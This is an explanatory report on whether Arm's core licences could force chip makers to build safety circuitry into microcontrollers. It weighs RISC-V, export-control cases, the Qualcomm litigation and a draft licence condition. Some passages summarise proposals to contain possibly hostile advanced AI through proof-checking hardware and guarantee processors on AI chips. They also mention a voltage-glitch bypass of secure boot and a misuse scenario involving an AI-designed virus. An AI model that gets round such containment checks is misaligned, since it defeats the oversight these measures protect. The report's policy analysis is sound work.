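# Arm licensing, RISC-V and the power to require safety circuitry in microcontrollers

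## What are microcontrollers, processor cores and instruction sets, and what is safety circuitry?

A microcontroller is a small, cheap chip that controls equipment, with a processor, memory and input/output circuits on a single piece of silicon. Microcontrollers run washing machine motors, pump valves and car windows. They are much slower and have much less memory than the processors in phones and laptops. *SoK* (Tan, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the security of Arm's microcontroller designs, gives typical speeds of several kilohertz to several hundred megahertz and memories of several hundred bytes to several megabytes. A microcontroller usually runs one specialised program, called its firmware.

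Most companies that sell microcontrollers do not design the processor inside them. They license it, and Arm, a British company, licenses out more of these designs than anyone else. If Arm's contracts required chip makers to build in hardware that limits what a machine can do, that hardware would end up in a huge number of motors, valves and vehicles. The obvious obstacle is RISC-V (pronounced "risk-five"), a processor standard that anyone may use without paying or asking permission, and that Chinese designers use widely. How much Arm can require through its contracts, and how much RISC-V weakens that power, depends on who supplies which part of a chip.

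### One motor controller, layer by layer

The Japanese chip maker Renesas sells a microcontroller called the R9A02G020, which drives brushless electric motors. At its launch, Renesas (2022) called it the industry's first RISC-V microcontroller optimised for advanced motor control. It is a useful example because nearly every layer comes from a different party.

The instruction set is at the bottom. It is a published document listing the commands a processor can carry out, such as adding two numbers, fetching the value at an address, or jumping to another line if a result is zero. It defines the interface between software and hardware but contains no circuits. The R9A02G020 uses the basic 32-bit form of RISC-V, which has only 40 instructions. RISC-V International, a Swiss non-profit, maintains the specification.

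The circuits come with the core, which is a particular design for carrying out an instruction set. According to Electronic Design, the core here is the N22 from Andes Technology. It can start one instruction while finishing another, multiplies and divides in hardware, and includes a unit that restricts access to memory. Another company could design a faster or smaller core for the same 40 instructions, with or without the memory unit, and programs that use only those instructions would still run. Two chips with the same instruction set can therefore differ completely in the protection they provide.

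Renesas builds the microcontroller around the core. Its product page lists 48 kilobytes of program memory, 16 kilobytes of working memory, converters that turn electrical signals into numbers, timers for driving the motor, and two watchdog timers, which can reset the chip if the program hangs. The chip runs at 32 megahertz, and the smaller of its two packages is 4 millimetres square.

Independent design houses write the motor-control software, which Renesas loads at the factory. An appliance maker then sets some parameters and connects a second chip, which sends commands to the motor controller over a serial line. The finished products include air conditioners, refrigerators, power tools, drones and toys.

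Renesas also builds motor controllers around Arm's cores. One is the RA2T1, the subject of CNX Software's *Renesas RA2T1 low-power Cortex-M23 MCUs target BLDC/PMSM motor applications* (2025). Side by side, the two chips have these suppliers:

| Layer | RISC-V motor controller | Arm motor controller |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | RISC-V, open to anyone | Arm's own, proprietary |
| Core | N22, from Andes Technology | Cortex-M23, from Arm |
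| Microcontroller | R9A02G020, from Renesas | RA2T1, from Renesas |
| Software | Design houses, loaded at the factory | Equipment makers, with Renesas's tools |

Arm owns its instruction set and also designs cores for it, including the Cortex-M family for microcontrollers. A chip maker signs a licence and typically owes a royalty, a payment for each chip shipped. Because many companies license the same design, each pays a fraction of what it would cost to develop one alone. Arm's customers have shipped more than 350 billion chips on these terms, according to its *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026). No company both owns the RISC-V instruction set and designs cores for it. A RISC-V core may still cost money, since Andes sells its designs. But a chip maker that dislikes Andes's terms can buy a RISC-V core elsewhere, or design one, and keep much of its software, whereas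 one that dislikes Arm's terms has to change instruction sets as well.

### Four kinds of safety circuitry

Safety circuitry is hardware that limits what a chip can run or do. The term covers features that have been common for years and one that has so far only been proposed, described below in order of strictness.

Memory protection is the mildest form of safety circuitry. A memory protection unit stores a short list of memory regions and whether software may read, write or execute code in each. The hardware checks every access against the list and blocks any that isn't allowed, so a bug in the code that handles outside messages cannot overwrite the code that turns a motor. The unit on Arm's microcontrollers is fairly crude, with few regions, whose sizes must be multiples of 32 bytes.

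A memory protection unit also does nothing unless the software switches it on. Tan and colleagues analysed 1,797 pieces of real firmware for Cortex-M chips and found that 1,773 never used one. Only ten ran any of their code with reduced privileges, so in the rest a bug anywhere could compromise the whole system. About four fifths of the sample was for chips made by Nordic, so the exact proportion may not hold for motor controllers, though earlier studies had also found that firmware rarely uses the unit. Requiring a core designer to include a safety circuit would therefore not ensure that the software uses it.

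Secure boot is stricter. When the chip powers up, a small program that nobody can alter checks the firmware's cryptographic signature, and the chip runs the firmware only if the manufacturer signed it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also describes the usual attack, in which the attacker swaps the firmware and then disturbs the chip's supply voltage at the exact moment of the check. On a chip without defences against this, the invalid signature can pass.

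An isolated execution area goes further by dividing the running chip in two. Arm's version, TrustZone, keeps keys and critical code on a secure side that ordinary code can reach only through fixed entry points. A Cortex-M chip has only one such area, so all the trusted software has to share it. Arm's reference software for the secure side has more than 117,000 lines of code, which creates many opportunities for mistakes.

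Products vary a lot in how much of this circuitry they have. CNX Software's *1GHz Renesas RA8T2 Cortex-M85 MCUs feature MRAM and EtherCAT* (2025) lists TrustZone, secure boot and tamper-detection pins among the features of the RA8T2, a motor controller on Arm's Cortex-M85 core that Renesas aims at factory automation and robots. CNX Software notes that the simpler RA2T1 has none of the three. Both are Renesas motor controllers licensed from Arm, so Arm's current licences evidently let the chip maker decide whether to include these features.

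### A chip that asks for a proof

The strictest kind of safety circuitry would run only code that carries a valid mathematical proof that it will behave well. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research proposed this in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They want to contain AI systems more capable than people, including ones that may be hostile, and they argue that proof is the only tool that keeps working however clever the adversary is.

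A proof is meant to show what a program can and cannot do, while a signature shows who approved it. Suppose a motor controller must never drive the motor above a certain speed, whatever its sensors report. People write this rule as a formal specification, a statement exact enough to use in a machine-checked proof. A programmer or an AI then writes the control program together with a proof that it meets the specification. Computer scientists call this package proof-carrying code, an idea George Necula put forward in his 1998 thesis. A checker on the chip goes through the proof and lets the program run only if every step holds.

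The scheme relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. Finding a proof can mean searching a space that grows exponentially with the proof's length. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the proof system Metamath that takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length. The proof's author therefore doesn't need to be trustworthy, and an AI can write both the program and the proof as long as it does not write the checker.

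Two of their terms recur in discussions of such hardware. "Provably compliant hardware" is a device that demonstrably keeps to a formal specification. Their examples are a lock that opens only for the correct key, a plane that will not fly into buildings and a graphics processor (GPU) that runs only proof-carrying code. A "provable contract" is secure hardware that governs such a device by checking whether an action satisfies the agreed rules before the action can happen. This is supposed to make a breach physically impossible, whereas a court deals with a breach of an ordinary contract afterwards.

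Tegmark and Omohundro want safety circuitry outside data centres too because, they argue, a computation only hurts people once it leads to an action in the world. In their example, terrorists have an AI design a virus, hire a laboratory to synthesise the DNA and release the virus from AI-controlled drones. Checks on the GPUs might stop the design stage. But capable models leak or come with open weights, and people run them on whatever machines they can get, so the plan adds checks in the DNA synthesiser and the drone's flight controls in case earlier ones fail.

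They would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move to GPUs and the factories that make them, and they ask for provable contracts in every "sensitive" device. Their list does not include refrigerators. Extending the requirement to microcontrollers in general is a further step, and the reason for it is that the industry sells the same chip for very different products. Renesas, for example, offers the same motor chip for drones, refrigerators and toys, so a rule that applies to the chip or the core can't easily single out the drones.

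The smaller of two difficulties is limited memory. A motor controller with 16 kilobytes of working memory has little room to check long proofs. A larger computer could check the proof instead and sign the program, leaving the small chip to verify the signature. Tegmark and Omohundro include signatures among the things a provable contract may check. With this approach, the smallest chips would need little more than good secure boot, but everyone would have to trust whoever holds the signing key.

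The larger difficulty is that a proof concerns a mathematical model of a device. Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that if no proof of a safety property exists, some violation of it must be possible, and a capable enough adversary may find it. Their argument doesn't cover attacks that the model leaves out. The voltage trick against secure boot makes the chip briefly stop behaving like its model, and a proof checker without defences could fail in the same way. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise this, and their list of unsolved problems includes a formal account of tampering and a general framework for provably compliant hardware that would bound the error in modelling physical things "from locks and motors to DNA synthesizers". A chip maker can buy memory protection, secure boot and isolated execution today, but could not simply order the proof checker.

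### Why a regulator would look to Arm

Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a global industry standard for safety circuitry and a legal mandate on everyone who provides sufficiently powerful hardware. Only a few companies provide GPUs, but many provide microcontrollers. Tan and colleagues report that more than 80 hardware vendors have licensed Cortex-M cores, and that 4.4 billion Cortex-M chips shipped in the last quarter of 2020 alone. Even more companies put those chips into products, too many for any inspectorate to visit.

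A regulator in this position looks for a supplier that all the chip makers depend on. One change to a widely licensed core would reach dozens of chip makers as they adopted the new design, and their customers through them, without separate negotiations with each. This only works if the chip makers can't switch to another core.

The best official evidence on that point comes from the US chip company Nvidia's proposed purchase of Arm. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether the new owner could harm rivals by refusing them Arm's designs or supplying them on worse terms. The CMA's *NVIDIA* (2021) found that it could. Arm had market power in processor designs for data centres, cars, games consoles and high-performance connected devices. The alternatives were weak, switching was hard, and customers had too little bargaining power. The CMA was worried about a company using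 this dependence on Arm for profit, but a safety regulator would rely on much the same dependence.

Microcontrollers are not on that list. Those high-performance devices mostly use Arm's larger Cortex-A cores, while Cortex-M serves the low-power end. The full text of the CMA's report records that the companies it consulted considered RISC-V viable for low-power connected devices but not for high-performance ones. Nvidia and Arm, which had an interest in playing down Arm's market power, called the low-power segment "commoditised". The companies consulted also told the CMA that changing supplier was difficult because it meant rebuilding software and losing familiar tools. Even so, dependence on Arm already looked weakest in the low-power segment in 2021, and that is the segment that includes microcontrollers.

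### AI chips are a different case

Engineers and policy researchers have worked out proposals for governing chips through hardware, but these are for AI accelerators, the large processors that train and run AI models. The most developed is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a tamper-proof enclosure surrounds the accelerator and a second chip, the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor monitors everything that goes in and out, and can certify facts about the work, such as that a training run stayed under some limit, or block work that breaks an agreed rule.

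Little of this applies to a motor controller. Petrie and Aarne start from the fact that frontier AI needs large numbers of accelerators, whose supply chain is "highly concentrated"; the CMA put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPUs above 90% in 2021. The chips sit in known buildings and go out of date fast. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in guarantees could displace older ones at the frontier within about four to eight years of a manufacturer starting work, whereas a pump controller can stay in service for decades. Their guarantee processor would ideally have about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which is still vastly more than a 32-megahertz microcontroller. Petrie and colleagues expect flexHEG to govern only the most compute-intensive frontier of AI. They speculate about fitting it to military drones, but immediately note the problem of ensuring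 that nobody swaps out the chip when a conflict begins.

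## What could Arm require of the companies that license its cores?

Arm could write almost any lawful term into a new licence, including one that requires safety circuitry. Whether the term would change many chips depends on which licences chip makers already hold and how well Arm could enforce it.

### How Arm sells its designs

The simplest arrangement is a licence for one core, such as the Cortex-M23. The chip maker pays a fee for the design files, on top of the royalty on each chip.

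Arm also sells access to many designs at once. Flexible Access suits companies, many of them small, that have not yet chosen a core. They pay little or nothing up front to try designs from a catalogue, then pay a licence fee only for those they use in a chip they send for manufacture. Total Access is for bigger customers, who pay a recurring fee for most of Arm's designs, including new cores as they are released. At the end of March 2026, Arm had 329 Flexible Access licences and 56 Total Access licences in force, up from 314 and 44 a year earlier. Arm (2026) says in its May letter to shareholders that more than half of its 30 largest customers have Total Access licences. These figures exclude companies that only license cores individually.

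An architecture licence lets a company design its own core for Arm's instruction set, as Qualcomm, the US maker of phone chips, does. Microcontroller makers mostly don't do this, because a small core is cheap to license and they would gain little by designing their own. Still, Arm's *Form 20-F* (2025), its annual filing with the US securities regulator, lists as a business risk that more customers may take an architecture licence and stop using Arm's cores. Those customers would not receive any safety feature that Arm built into its own cores.

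Arm's revenue for the year to March 2026 was $4,920 million, made up of $2,613 million in royalties and $2,307 million in licence fees and other income. Arm's customers reported shipping about 7.9 billion chips in the first three months of 2025. If they kept up that pace over the following year, the average royalty would be about eight cents a chip. The royalty on a microcontroller is probably a good deal lower, since the main processors in smartphones brought in about 46% of royalties in the year to March 2025. A safety circuit that added a few cents to a microcontroller could therefore cost the chip maker as much as Arm's royalty does.

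### What licensees must do now, and what Arm leaves to them

Arm's licences already restrict what a chip maker may do. Arm says most of them give "usage rights for specific applications", so a licence that treats one kind of product differently from another would not be new. But it would bind only the company that signed it. If Renesas promised Arm that it would sell a motor chip only for refrigerators, that promise would not bind a drone maker that bought the chip from a distributor.

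Arm also limits how licensees can change the core. A licensee of a Cortex-M design can choose among settings that Arm provides, such as whether to include a memory protection unit and how many regions it has, but has no general right to redesign the circuit. Arm lets licensees of some newer Cortex-M cores add their own instructions in a space reserved for them. These limits are meant to let software written for one company's Cortex-M33 run on another's.

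Architecture licensees design their own circuits, so they have to show that the result obeys the instruction set. They do this with Arm's tests, the Arm Compliance Kit. The kit came up in court in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm wins architecture breach verdict against Arm but gets just $2* reports that Qualcomm accused Arm of deliberately withholding it. A regulator might build on Arm's existing routine of having licensees run prescribed tests on a design, but it would need different tests. Compatibility tests check whether a core carries out instructions correctly, not whether a finished chip can withstand the voltage manipulation that defeats secure boot.

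The chip maker decides what goes outside the core. Arm presents this as an attraction, since designers can add graphics, Wi-Fi or image processing to suit their market. Most of the parts that secure boot needs are also outside the core, so the chip maker decides on those too: the unalterable start-up program, the storage for keys and any circuit that speeds up the signature check.

TrustZone is a good test of how much Arm requires today, because it is Arm's own technology and part of it is in the core. Arm brought it to microcontrollers with the Armv8-M architecture. Older cores, including the Cortex-M0, M3, M4 and M7, cannot have it, and chip makers still sell plenty of chips that use them. The Cortex-M23 and M33 can, but Arm lets the chip maker decide whether to include it when configuring the core. Renesas, for example, built its RA2T1 motor controller on a Cortex-M23 without TrustZone.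 A chip maker that does include it also has to divide memory and peripherals between the secure and ordinary sides, partly with circuits of its own, and somebody has to write software for both.

Arm could make TrustZone compulsory without changing any contract by shipping its next Cortex-M core with no setting to remove it. This looks like the easiest safety requirement for Arm to impose, since nobody would have to check whether licensees complied. It would also achieve the least, because most of the firmware that Tan and colleagues examined did not even use the memory protection unit, and there is no obvious reason why its programmers would take up a harder feature. To change what chips actually run, Arm would need a licence term specifying the state in which they leave the factory.

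### A draft condition

Secure boot is a better subject for such a term than TrustZone, because it decides which firmware runs at all. In plain words, a licence condition might read:

> The licensee may use this core only in chips that do not run firmware without a valid signature from an approved signer. The check must be permanently on when the chip leaves the factory. The licensee will give an approved laboratory samples and design files on request. This licence does not cover any chip model that fails the laboratory's tests.

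This is a reconstruction from the way Arm licenses now, not a quotation from any contract or bill. Most of its phrases cause trouble.

If every appliance maker counts as an "approved signer" of its own firmware, the condition stops strangers from tampering but lets the maker run anything it wants. If only a public body counts, that body has to examine the firmware of every washing machine and pump, and every later update. The proof checker that Tegmark and Omohundro imagine would remove this bottleneck by letting a machine do the examining. Until someone builds one, the choice of signer largely determines how strict the condition is, and Arm is badly placed to make that choice.

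The same chip may go into toys and drones, so an exemption for low-risk products would be hard to police. Exempting small chips would also exempt the motor controllers. Chips that have both Arm and RISC-V cores are another possible gap. The RP2350, a microcontroller that Raspberry Pi launched in 2024, has two Cortex-M33 cores and two RISC-V cores, and the user picks which pair to run. The draft covers this case because it defines the requirement by what the chip won't run. A version that applied only to firmware for the Arm core would not cover it.

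In principle, a licence for a core can govern circuits that Arm did not design, since two companies may agree on anything lawful, and Arm's royalty already attaches to the whole chip. But the wording greatly affects what Arm can do about a breach. If the licensee merely promises to include secure boot and breaks that promise, Arm can sue for its losses, but it has probably lost nothing, because the people at risk are the owners of the pump or the car. The draft instead licenses only chips with working secure boot. Arm could then try to stop sales of a chip without it, as it would with any unlicensed copy of its design. A court might still hesitate to treat a missing circuit elsewhere on the chip as a misuse of Arm's core.

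Arm would also need to know when a chip had failed, and it has little practice in inspecting silicon. It relies on licensees to report their shipments, and it lists its "ability to verify royalty amounts owed to us" among the uncertainties in its business. Arm has a direct financial reason to count chips, which is also simpler than testing whether their boot check resists attack. Someone could pay laboratories to do the testing, but a passing sample would be weak evidence about a later production run if the maker changed a setting at the factory. Arm would face a further difficulty in China, where it reaches customers through a company called Arm China. Arm says that neither it nor its controlling shareholder, the Japanese group SoftBank, controls that company.

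Some of the licences Arm has already signed are perpetual, and Arm cannot change them on its own. Others give the customer a library of current and future designs for the length of the contract, so a Total Access customer may be entitled to next year's core on this year's terms, depending on its contract. The condition would first apply to new customers, renewals and cores that existing contracts don't cover, so it would reach the biggest licensees late. A company with a perpetual licence for an older core, which is often good enough for a washing machine motor, could keep making chips without secure boot for as long as anyone bought them.

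Arm has some leverage over these companies because it supplies technical support, patches and bug fixes for its designs, and because a chip maker that wants the latest core must return to Arm for it. Using that leverage to press an existing customer into accepting a new term is risky, as Arm found out with Qualcomm.

### What happened when Arm ended a licence

The most severe penalty in the draft is losing the licence. Arm's dispute with Qualcomm is the best recent evidence of how effective that penalty is against a determined opponent.

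Nuvia, a start-up, held an architecture licence from Arm and was designing its own cores. Qualcomm, which had a separate architecture licence, bought Nuvia in 2021. Arm maintained that Nuvia needed its consent to transfer the licence and had not obtained it, and in March 2022 Arm ended Nuvia's licence. Arm argued that the licence's termination terms required Nuvia and Qualcomm to destroy the technology Nuvia had developed. They didn't, and on 31 August 2022 Arm sued both in the federal court in Delaware, seeking an order that they stop using the technology and destroy it.

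Qualcomm kept developing the designs, which led to its Snapdragon X laptop chips. When the case came to trial in December 2024, the jury decided that Qualcomm's own licence covered the disputed technology and that Qualcomm had not breached Nuvia's licence, but could not agree on whether Nuvia had. Arm asked the judge, Maryellen Noreika, to set aside the two findings or order a new trial, and The Star's *Arm plans to appeal final ruling in Qualcomm dispute* (2025) reports that she refused both requests. On 30 September 2025 she also ruled in Nuvia's favour on the question the jury had left open. Qualcomm (2025) called the result a "complete victory". Arm appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, and the appeal was still pending according to Arm's accounts for the year to March 2026.

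While that case was running, Arm also notified Qualcomm that Qualcomm had breached its own architecture licence. Losing that licence would have threatened every core Qualcomm designs for Arm's instruction set. In January 2025, Arm withdrew the notice and told Qualcomm that it would not terminate the licence, according to Thurrott's *Qualcomm Declares “Complete Litigation Victory” Over Arm*.

So three and a half years after Arm ended a licence, no court had ordered anyone to destroy anything, because Qualcomm had a second licence that the jury thought covered the same technology. A large microcontroller maker may well be in a similar position, with several Arm licences from different years, and could argue that an older one without the safety condition covers the chip in dispute. To prevent this, Arm would have to write each new licence so that it took priority over the old ones, and the customer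 would have to agree.

A small chip maker with one licence for one Cortex-M core is much more vulnerable than Qualcomm. It has no other licence to rely on, and it uses a core that Arm designed, whereas Nuvia's engineers designed their own. It also has less money for lawyers. The penalty therefore probably works best against the companies with the fewest chips on the market.

Qualcomm's countersuit shows that Arm also faces legal risk in a dispute with a licensee. Qualcomm filed it in April 2024 over deliveries that it said Arm owed under the architecture licence, and later added claims about the breach notice and competition. On 13 October 2026 a Delaware jury found that Arm had breached that licence and intentionally interfered with Qualcomm's business with Meta, as Law360's *Qualcomm Secures $2 In License Breach, Interference Trial* reports. The jury awarded one dollar on each of those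 two claims and, according to Tom's Hardware, rejected several others, so both companies declared victory.

The two-dollar award matters for the draft condition because courts award a token sum when someone proves a breach but no measurable loss, and Arm would be in that position if a licensee left out a safety circuit. Qualcomm may still gain more. Design & Reuse's *Qualcomm Wins Key Claims Against Arm, but Damages Total Just $2*, an EE Times story from 22 October 2026, reports that Noreika still had to decide on a remedy that could let Qualcomm suspend royalty payments for up to five years. A licensor that enforces a safety condition by withholding tools or support therefore needs a contract that clearly allows it, or the licensor may itself be in breach.

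### Who could make Arm do it

Without outside pressure, Arm has little reason to require safety circuitry. Its stated objective is to make its technology a global standard, and its directors want more customers of more kinds. A condition that raises costs and brings in inspectors works against both aims. Arm does have some interest in safer chips, since it acknowledges that security flaws associated with its products could expose it to liability and damage its brand. That gives it a reason to offer good safety circuitry, which it does, but forcing the circuitry on unwilling buyers would send some of them to a competitor. How many would go depends on the cost of leaving Arm.

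Hsiao (2026), in *Arm's quarterly revenue rises 27% as licensing outpaces smartphone-weighed royalties*, reports record revenue of $1.44 billion for the quarter to September 2026, with demand moving towards data centres and most of the gain coming from licensing deals. As data centres bring in more of the money, Arm has less to lose if a new requirement annoys the makers of motor controllers, but it also has less reason to spend its lawyers' time on those companies. Its five largest customers provide about 57% of its revenue, so it will hesitate to impose a new obligation on them.

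Parliament could pass a law obliging Arm to include the condition, because Arm is an English company with its head office in Cambridge. So far, Britain has instead regulated product security through the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act of 2022, which puts duties on the companies that make, import and distribute connected consumer products, whatever core is inside. The advantage of a licence condition is that it would also apply abroad. It would cover a Japanese chip with an Arm core in a pump sold in Brazil, which a British product law does not.

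Britain and the United States already use export controls to limit what Arm may license. Arm needs a government export licence, which is separate from the licences it grants its customers, to supply certain powerful processors to China and some other countries. Officials could in theory grant export licences only for designs with safety circuitry, but this would be hard to apply to microcontrollers. The controls Arm describes cover high-performance and advanced computing above set performance thresholds, and Cortex-M cores fall far below them. Arm has also met demand by licensing cores that stay under the thresholds, as any supplier could be expected to do. Governments can get Arm to stop supplying a customer, as it did with Huawei in 2019, but that is a cruder measure than setting conditions on what it supplies.

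Competition law limits the conditions Arm could impose. Arm accepts that it is subject to antitrust law in several jurisdictions and that regulators have occasionally investigated it. A dominant company takes a risk when it imposes burdensome terms on customers, and a greater one when those terms oblige them to buy something else from it. If Arm required TrustZone specifically, the condition would look like a way to sell more Arm technology. It would be easier to defend if licensees could use any circuit that passed a published test. Arm would have a better defence still if a statute required the condition, because UK competition law exempts conduct required by another law.

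The markets in which the CMA found that Arm had market power did not include low-power devices such as microcontrollers. If Arm isn't dominant there, competition law gives it more freedom to set licence terms, but customers can also refuse those terms and use other cores instead.

### The direct route: the Chip Security Act

Some members of the US Congress want to impose requirements on AI chips by law, without going through the licensor. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require advanced chips under export control to carry a means of verifying their location, so that the authorities can detect smuggling. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a bill that would have the Commerce Department require chip makers to do more to keep AI technology from reaching China illegally. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved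 it by voice vote on 26 March 2026, with support from both parties. It still needed to pass the full House and the Senate and receive the president's signature. The bill gained momentum partly from a criminal case the week before, in which prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

Set beside the draft licence condition, the bill has the simpler design:

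| | Draft condition in Arm's licences | Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who imposes it | Arm, by contract | US government, by law |
| Chips | Microcontrollers with Arm cores | Advanced AI chips under export control |
| Feature | Secure boot | Location verification, as introduced |
| Existing licences | Mostly unaffected | No obstacle |
| Who enforces it | Arm, in court | Commerce Department |

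A statute applies without the chip maker's agreement, even if the company holds an older contract. The government can inspect and penalize companies in ways that no licensor can, and it doesn't have to prove that it lost money. It also starts with advanced AI chips, which are easier to regulate. A few companies design them, and each chip sells for thousands of dollars, so a feature that adds a dollar to the cost is barely noticeable. The same dollar could exceed the price of a microcontroller whose maker pays Arm a few cents.

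The bill relies on US export controls, so it covers AI chips but not the microcontrollers in a washing machine. Congress could extend the duty to microcontrollers sold in the United States, but it would then have to deal with dozens of vendors and most of the world's equipment makers, and the law would still miss the many chips that never enter the country. A term in Arm's licence would be most useful for those chips, provided their makers kept using Arm's cores.

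## What happened when Chinese firms were cut off from Arm designs?

Arm has twice withheld designs from Chinese companies because of export controls. It stopped working with Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, for about five months in 2019. In 2022 it reportedly decided it could not sell its fastest server cores to Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company. Neither case involved safety circuitry, but any licence condition relies on the threat that Arm will stop supplying a chip maker, and these cases are good evidence of how effective that threat is.

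### Huawei, May to October 2019

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, keeps an Entity List of organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. On 16 May 2019 it added Huawei and 68 affiliates outside the United States, including HiSilicon, the subsidiary that designs Huawei's chips. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cites an indictment accusing Huawei of getting US goods, technology and services to Iran without permission. BIS also said it would presume against granting any licence to supply Huawei or these affiliates.

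Arm told its staff to suspend business with Huawei the same day. The BBC news story *Huawei* revealed the internal memos later that month. Staff had to halt "all active contracts, support entitlements, and any pending engagements" because Arm's designs contained "US origin technology". They could not send software or updates to Huawei, or discuss technical matters with it. If they met Huawei's engineers at an industry event, they were to "politely decline and stop" any conversation about the business. Arm warned them they could be personally liable for breaking the rules.

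On 20 May the US government issued a 90-day licence that let suppliers maintain existing networks and phones and tell Huawei about security flaws. Arm believed this licence did not apply to it. The BBC could not establish whether the Commerce Department had advised Arm to stop or Arm had interpreted the rules itself.

Huawei could go on making its existing chips. A source at Arm thought the ban would not affect the Kirin 985, a phone processor due later that year, but said Huawei would probably have to rebuild the next Kirin chip from scratch. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, also expected existing products to continue under licences already agreed. According to Klaehne, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, Huawei had a perpetual licence for Armv8, then the current version of Arm's architecture. That would have let HiSilicon keep designing its own Armv8 cores, but would not have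 given Huawei the right to use new cores designed by Arm. Another analyst told the BBC that losing Arm was an "insurmountable obstacle" for Huawei, but the suspension ended too soon to test this.

The first public sign of a reversal came on 25 September, when Arm China, which handles Arm's licensing in the country, announced at a press conference in Shenzhen that Huawei could use both Armv8 and its successor, Armv9. TechNode, a news site covering Chinese technology, reports that Arm China also claimed that neither it nor Arm had ever suspended supplies. That claim is hard to reconcile with the memos, which are better evidence of what Arm told its staff, although some deliveries may have continued.

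Arm confirmed the change a month later. Tomás's *Arm to continue supplying Huawei with mobile chip designs* reports that, after a "comprehensive review", Arm had determined that both architectures were of UK origin and that it could support HiSilicon. In the statement quoted in The Register's *Arm says it can flog chip blueprints to Chinese giant* (2019), the wording is "non-US origin". Arm had told the US authorities of its conclusion.

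### The 25% rule

In May Arm told its staff that its designs contained US technology, but by October it had found that the designs were not of US origin. Both can be true because US export rules allow a certain amount of US content in something made abroad.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard set out the rules for its clients after the listing. A design falls under US jurisdiction if it is in the United States, originated there, or is the direct product of certain US technology. A design made elsewhere is also covered if controlled US content makes up more than 25% of its value. Content is "controlled" if it would itself need an export licence for the country in question. The limit is lower for a few destinations, such as Iran, and for some sensitive items any controlled US content is enough.

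Suppose a core design is worth $10 million and contains $2 million of controlled US technology. The US share is 20%, so Arm can send the design from Cambridge to Huawei without a US export licence. If the US technology is worth $3 million, the share is 30% and Arm needs a licence, which BIS will almost certainly refuse.

The parts are hard to value because a core is a single set of design files, and nobody sells the Texas engineers' section separately from the Cambridge engineers' section. The supplier values the parts itself and, to use the allowance for technology, must send the US government a one-time report explaining the valuation. This leaves some room for judgement, and Arm had a strong commercial reason to reach a figure under the limit.

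The clearest confirmation that Arm relied on this rule came when it launched Armv9 in 2021. Caixin Global's *Arm Says Its Latest Chip Architecture Could Be Made Available to Huawei* (2021) reports that Ian Smythe, an Arm vice-president, acknowledged that the architecture contained some US intellectual property but put the share below 25%. "UK origin" in 2019 therefore probably meant that the US share was under the limit. Arm's announcements were about architectures, and a core designed in one of its US offices could have a higher US share than the instruction set it implements, so clearing Armv9 would not necessarily clear every Armv9 core.

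The listing applies to everything under US jurisdiction, including goods that most buyers could get without an export licence. If Arm's review had reached the opposite conclusion, Huawei could have lost access to new Cortex-M cores as well as the ones for phones and servers.

The United States can also change which products fall under its jurisdiction. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS widened the range of foreign-made items that need an export licence for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. Access to an architecture is also of limited use without a factory to make the chips. By 2021 the United States had tightened its sanctions on Huawei, and Caixin Global pointed out that Huawei would still have to find a manufacturer able and willing to make any chip it designed with Armv9.

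### The server cores that Alibaba could not buy

Arm's Neoverse cores are for data centres. The V series puts performance first, while the N series is for energy efficiency and the E series for throughput (Clarke, *ARM declines to license Neoverse V series to Alibaba*). In December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba could not buy the latest V-series design. Reuters' *U.S., UK export controls hit China's access to Arm's chip designs* (2022) reports that Arm had concluded that the United States and Britain would not approve the export, though the story is often described as a government refusal. This was the first known time Arm had decided it could not export its most advanced designs to China.

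News reports differed on which rule was responsible. Silicon UK's *ARM Refuses To Sell Advanced Chip Designs To Alibaba* cited the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. Clarke cited the October 2022 US controls on advanced computing. Tom's Hardware's *China's Access to Arm's Advanced Chip Designs Limited by U.S. Export Controls* cited both, and added that the V series counted as American technology.

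Arm later gave a simpler explanation in its annual filing for the year to March 2026. It said that the V series meets or exceeds performance thresholds in both the US and the UK rules, so Arm needs export licences from both countries before it can deliver to customers in China. The argument that saved Arm's relationship with Huawei doesn't apply here, because Britain itself controls the export of these cores. The licence requirement applies even if the buyer isn't on a blacklist.

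Microcontroller cores fall far below these thresholds, which have not stopped Chinese companies from building Arm servers. Alibaba's 128-core Yitian 710 server processor uses a different Armv9 design, according to Tom's Hardware. Arm says the restrictions have not had a material effect on its business so far.

### Arm China

An agreement with Arm gives Arm China exclusive rights to sublicense certain Arm designs to customers in mainland China, and nearly all of Arm's Chinese revenue comes through it. Under the agreement, Arm China may not develop its own processor cores and needs Arm's consent to develop products derived from Arm's designs.

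Arm set up Arm China in 2018 as a joint venture with Chinese investors and kept 49%. In March 2022 it transferred its whole stake to a subsidiary of SoftBank, its controlling shareholder. The owners today are:

| Owner | Share of Arm China |
|---|---|
| Acetone Limited, which SoftBank controls | about 48% |
| HOPU Investment Management, a Chinese investment firm | about 35% |
| Other Chinese parties | about 17% |

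Arm owns a non-voting 10% stake in Acetone, which gives it an indirect interest of about 4.8% in Arm China. SoftBank's side appoints only a minority of Arm China's directors. One of them is Arm's chief commercial officer, but Arm itself has no right to a seat.

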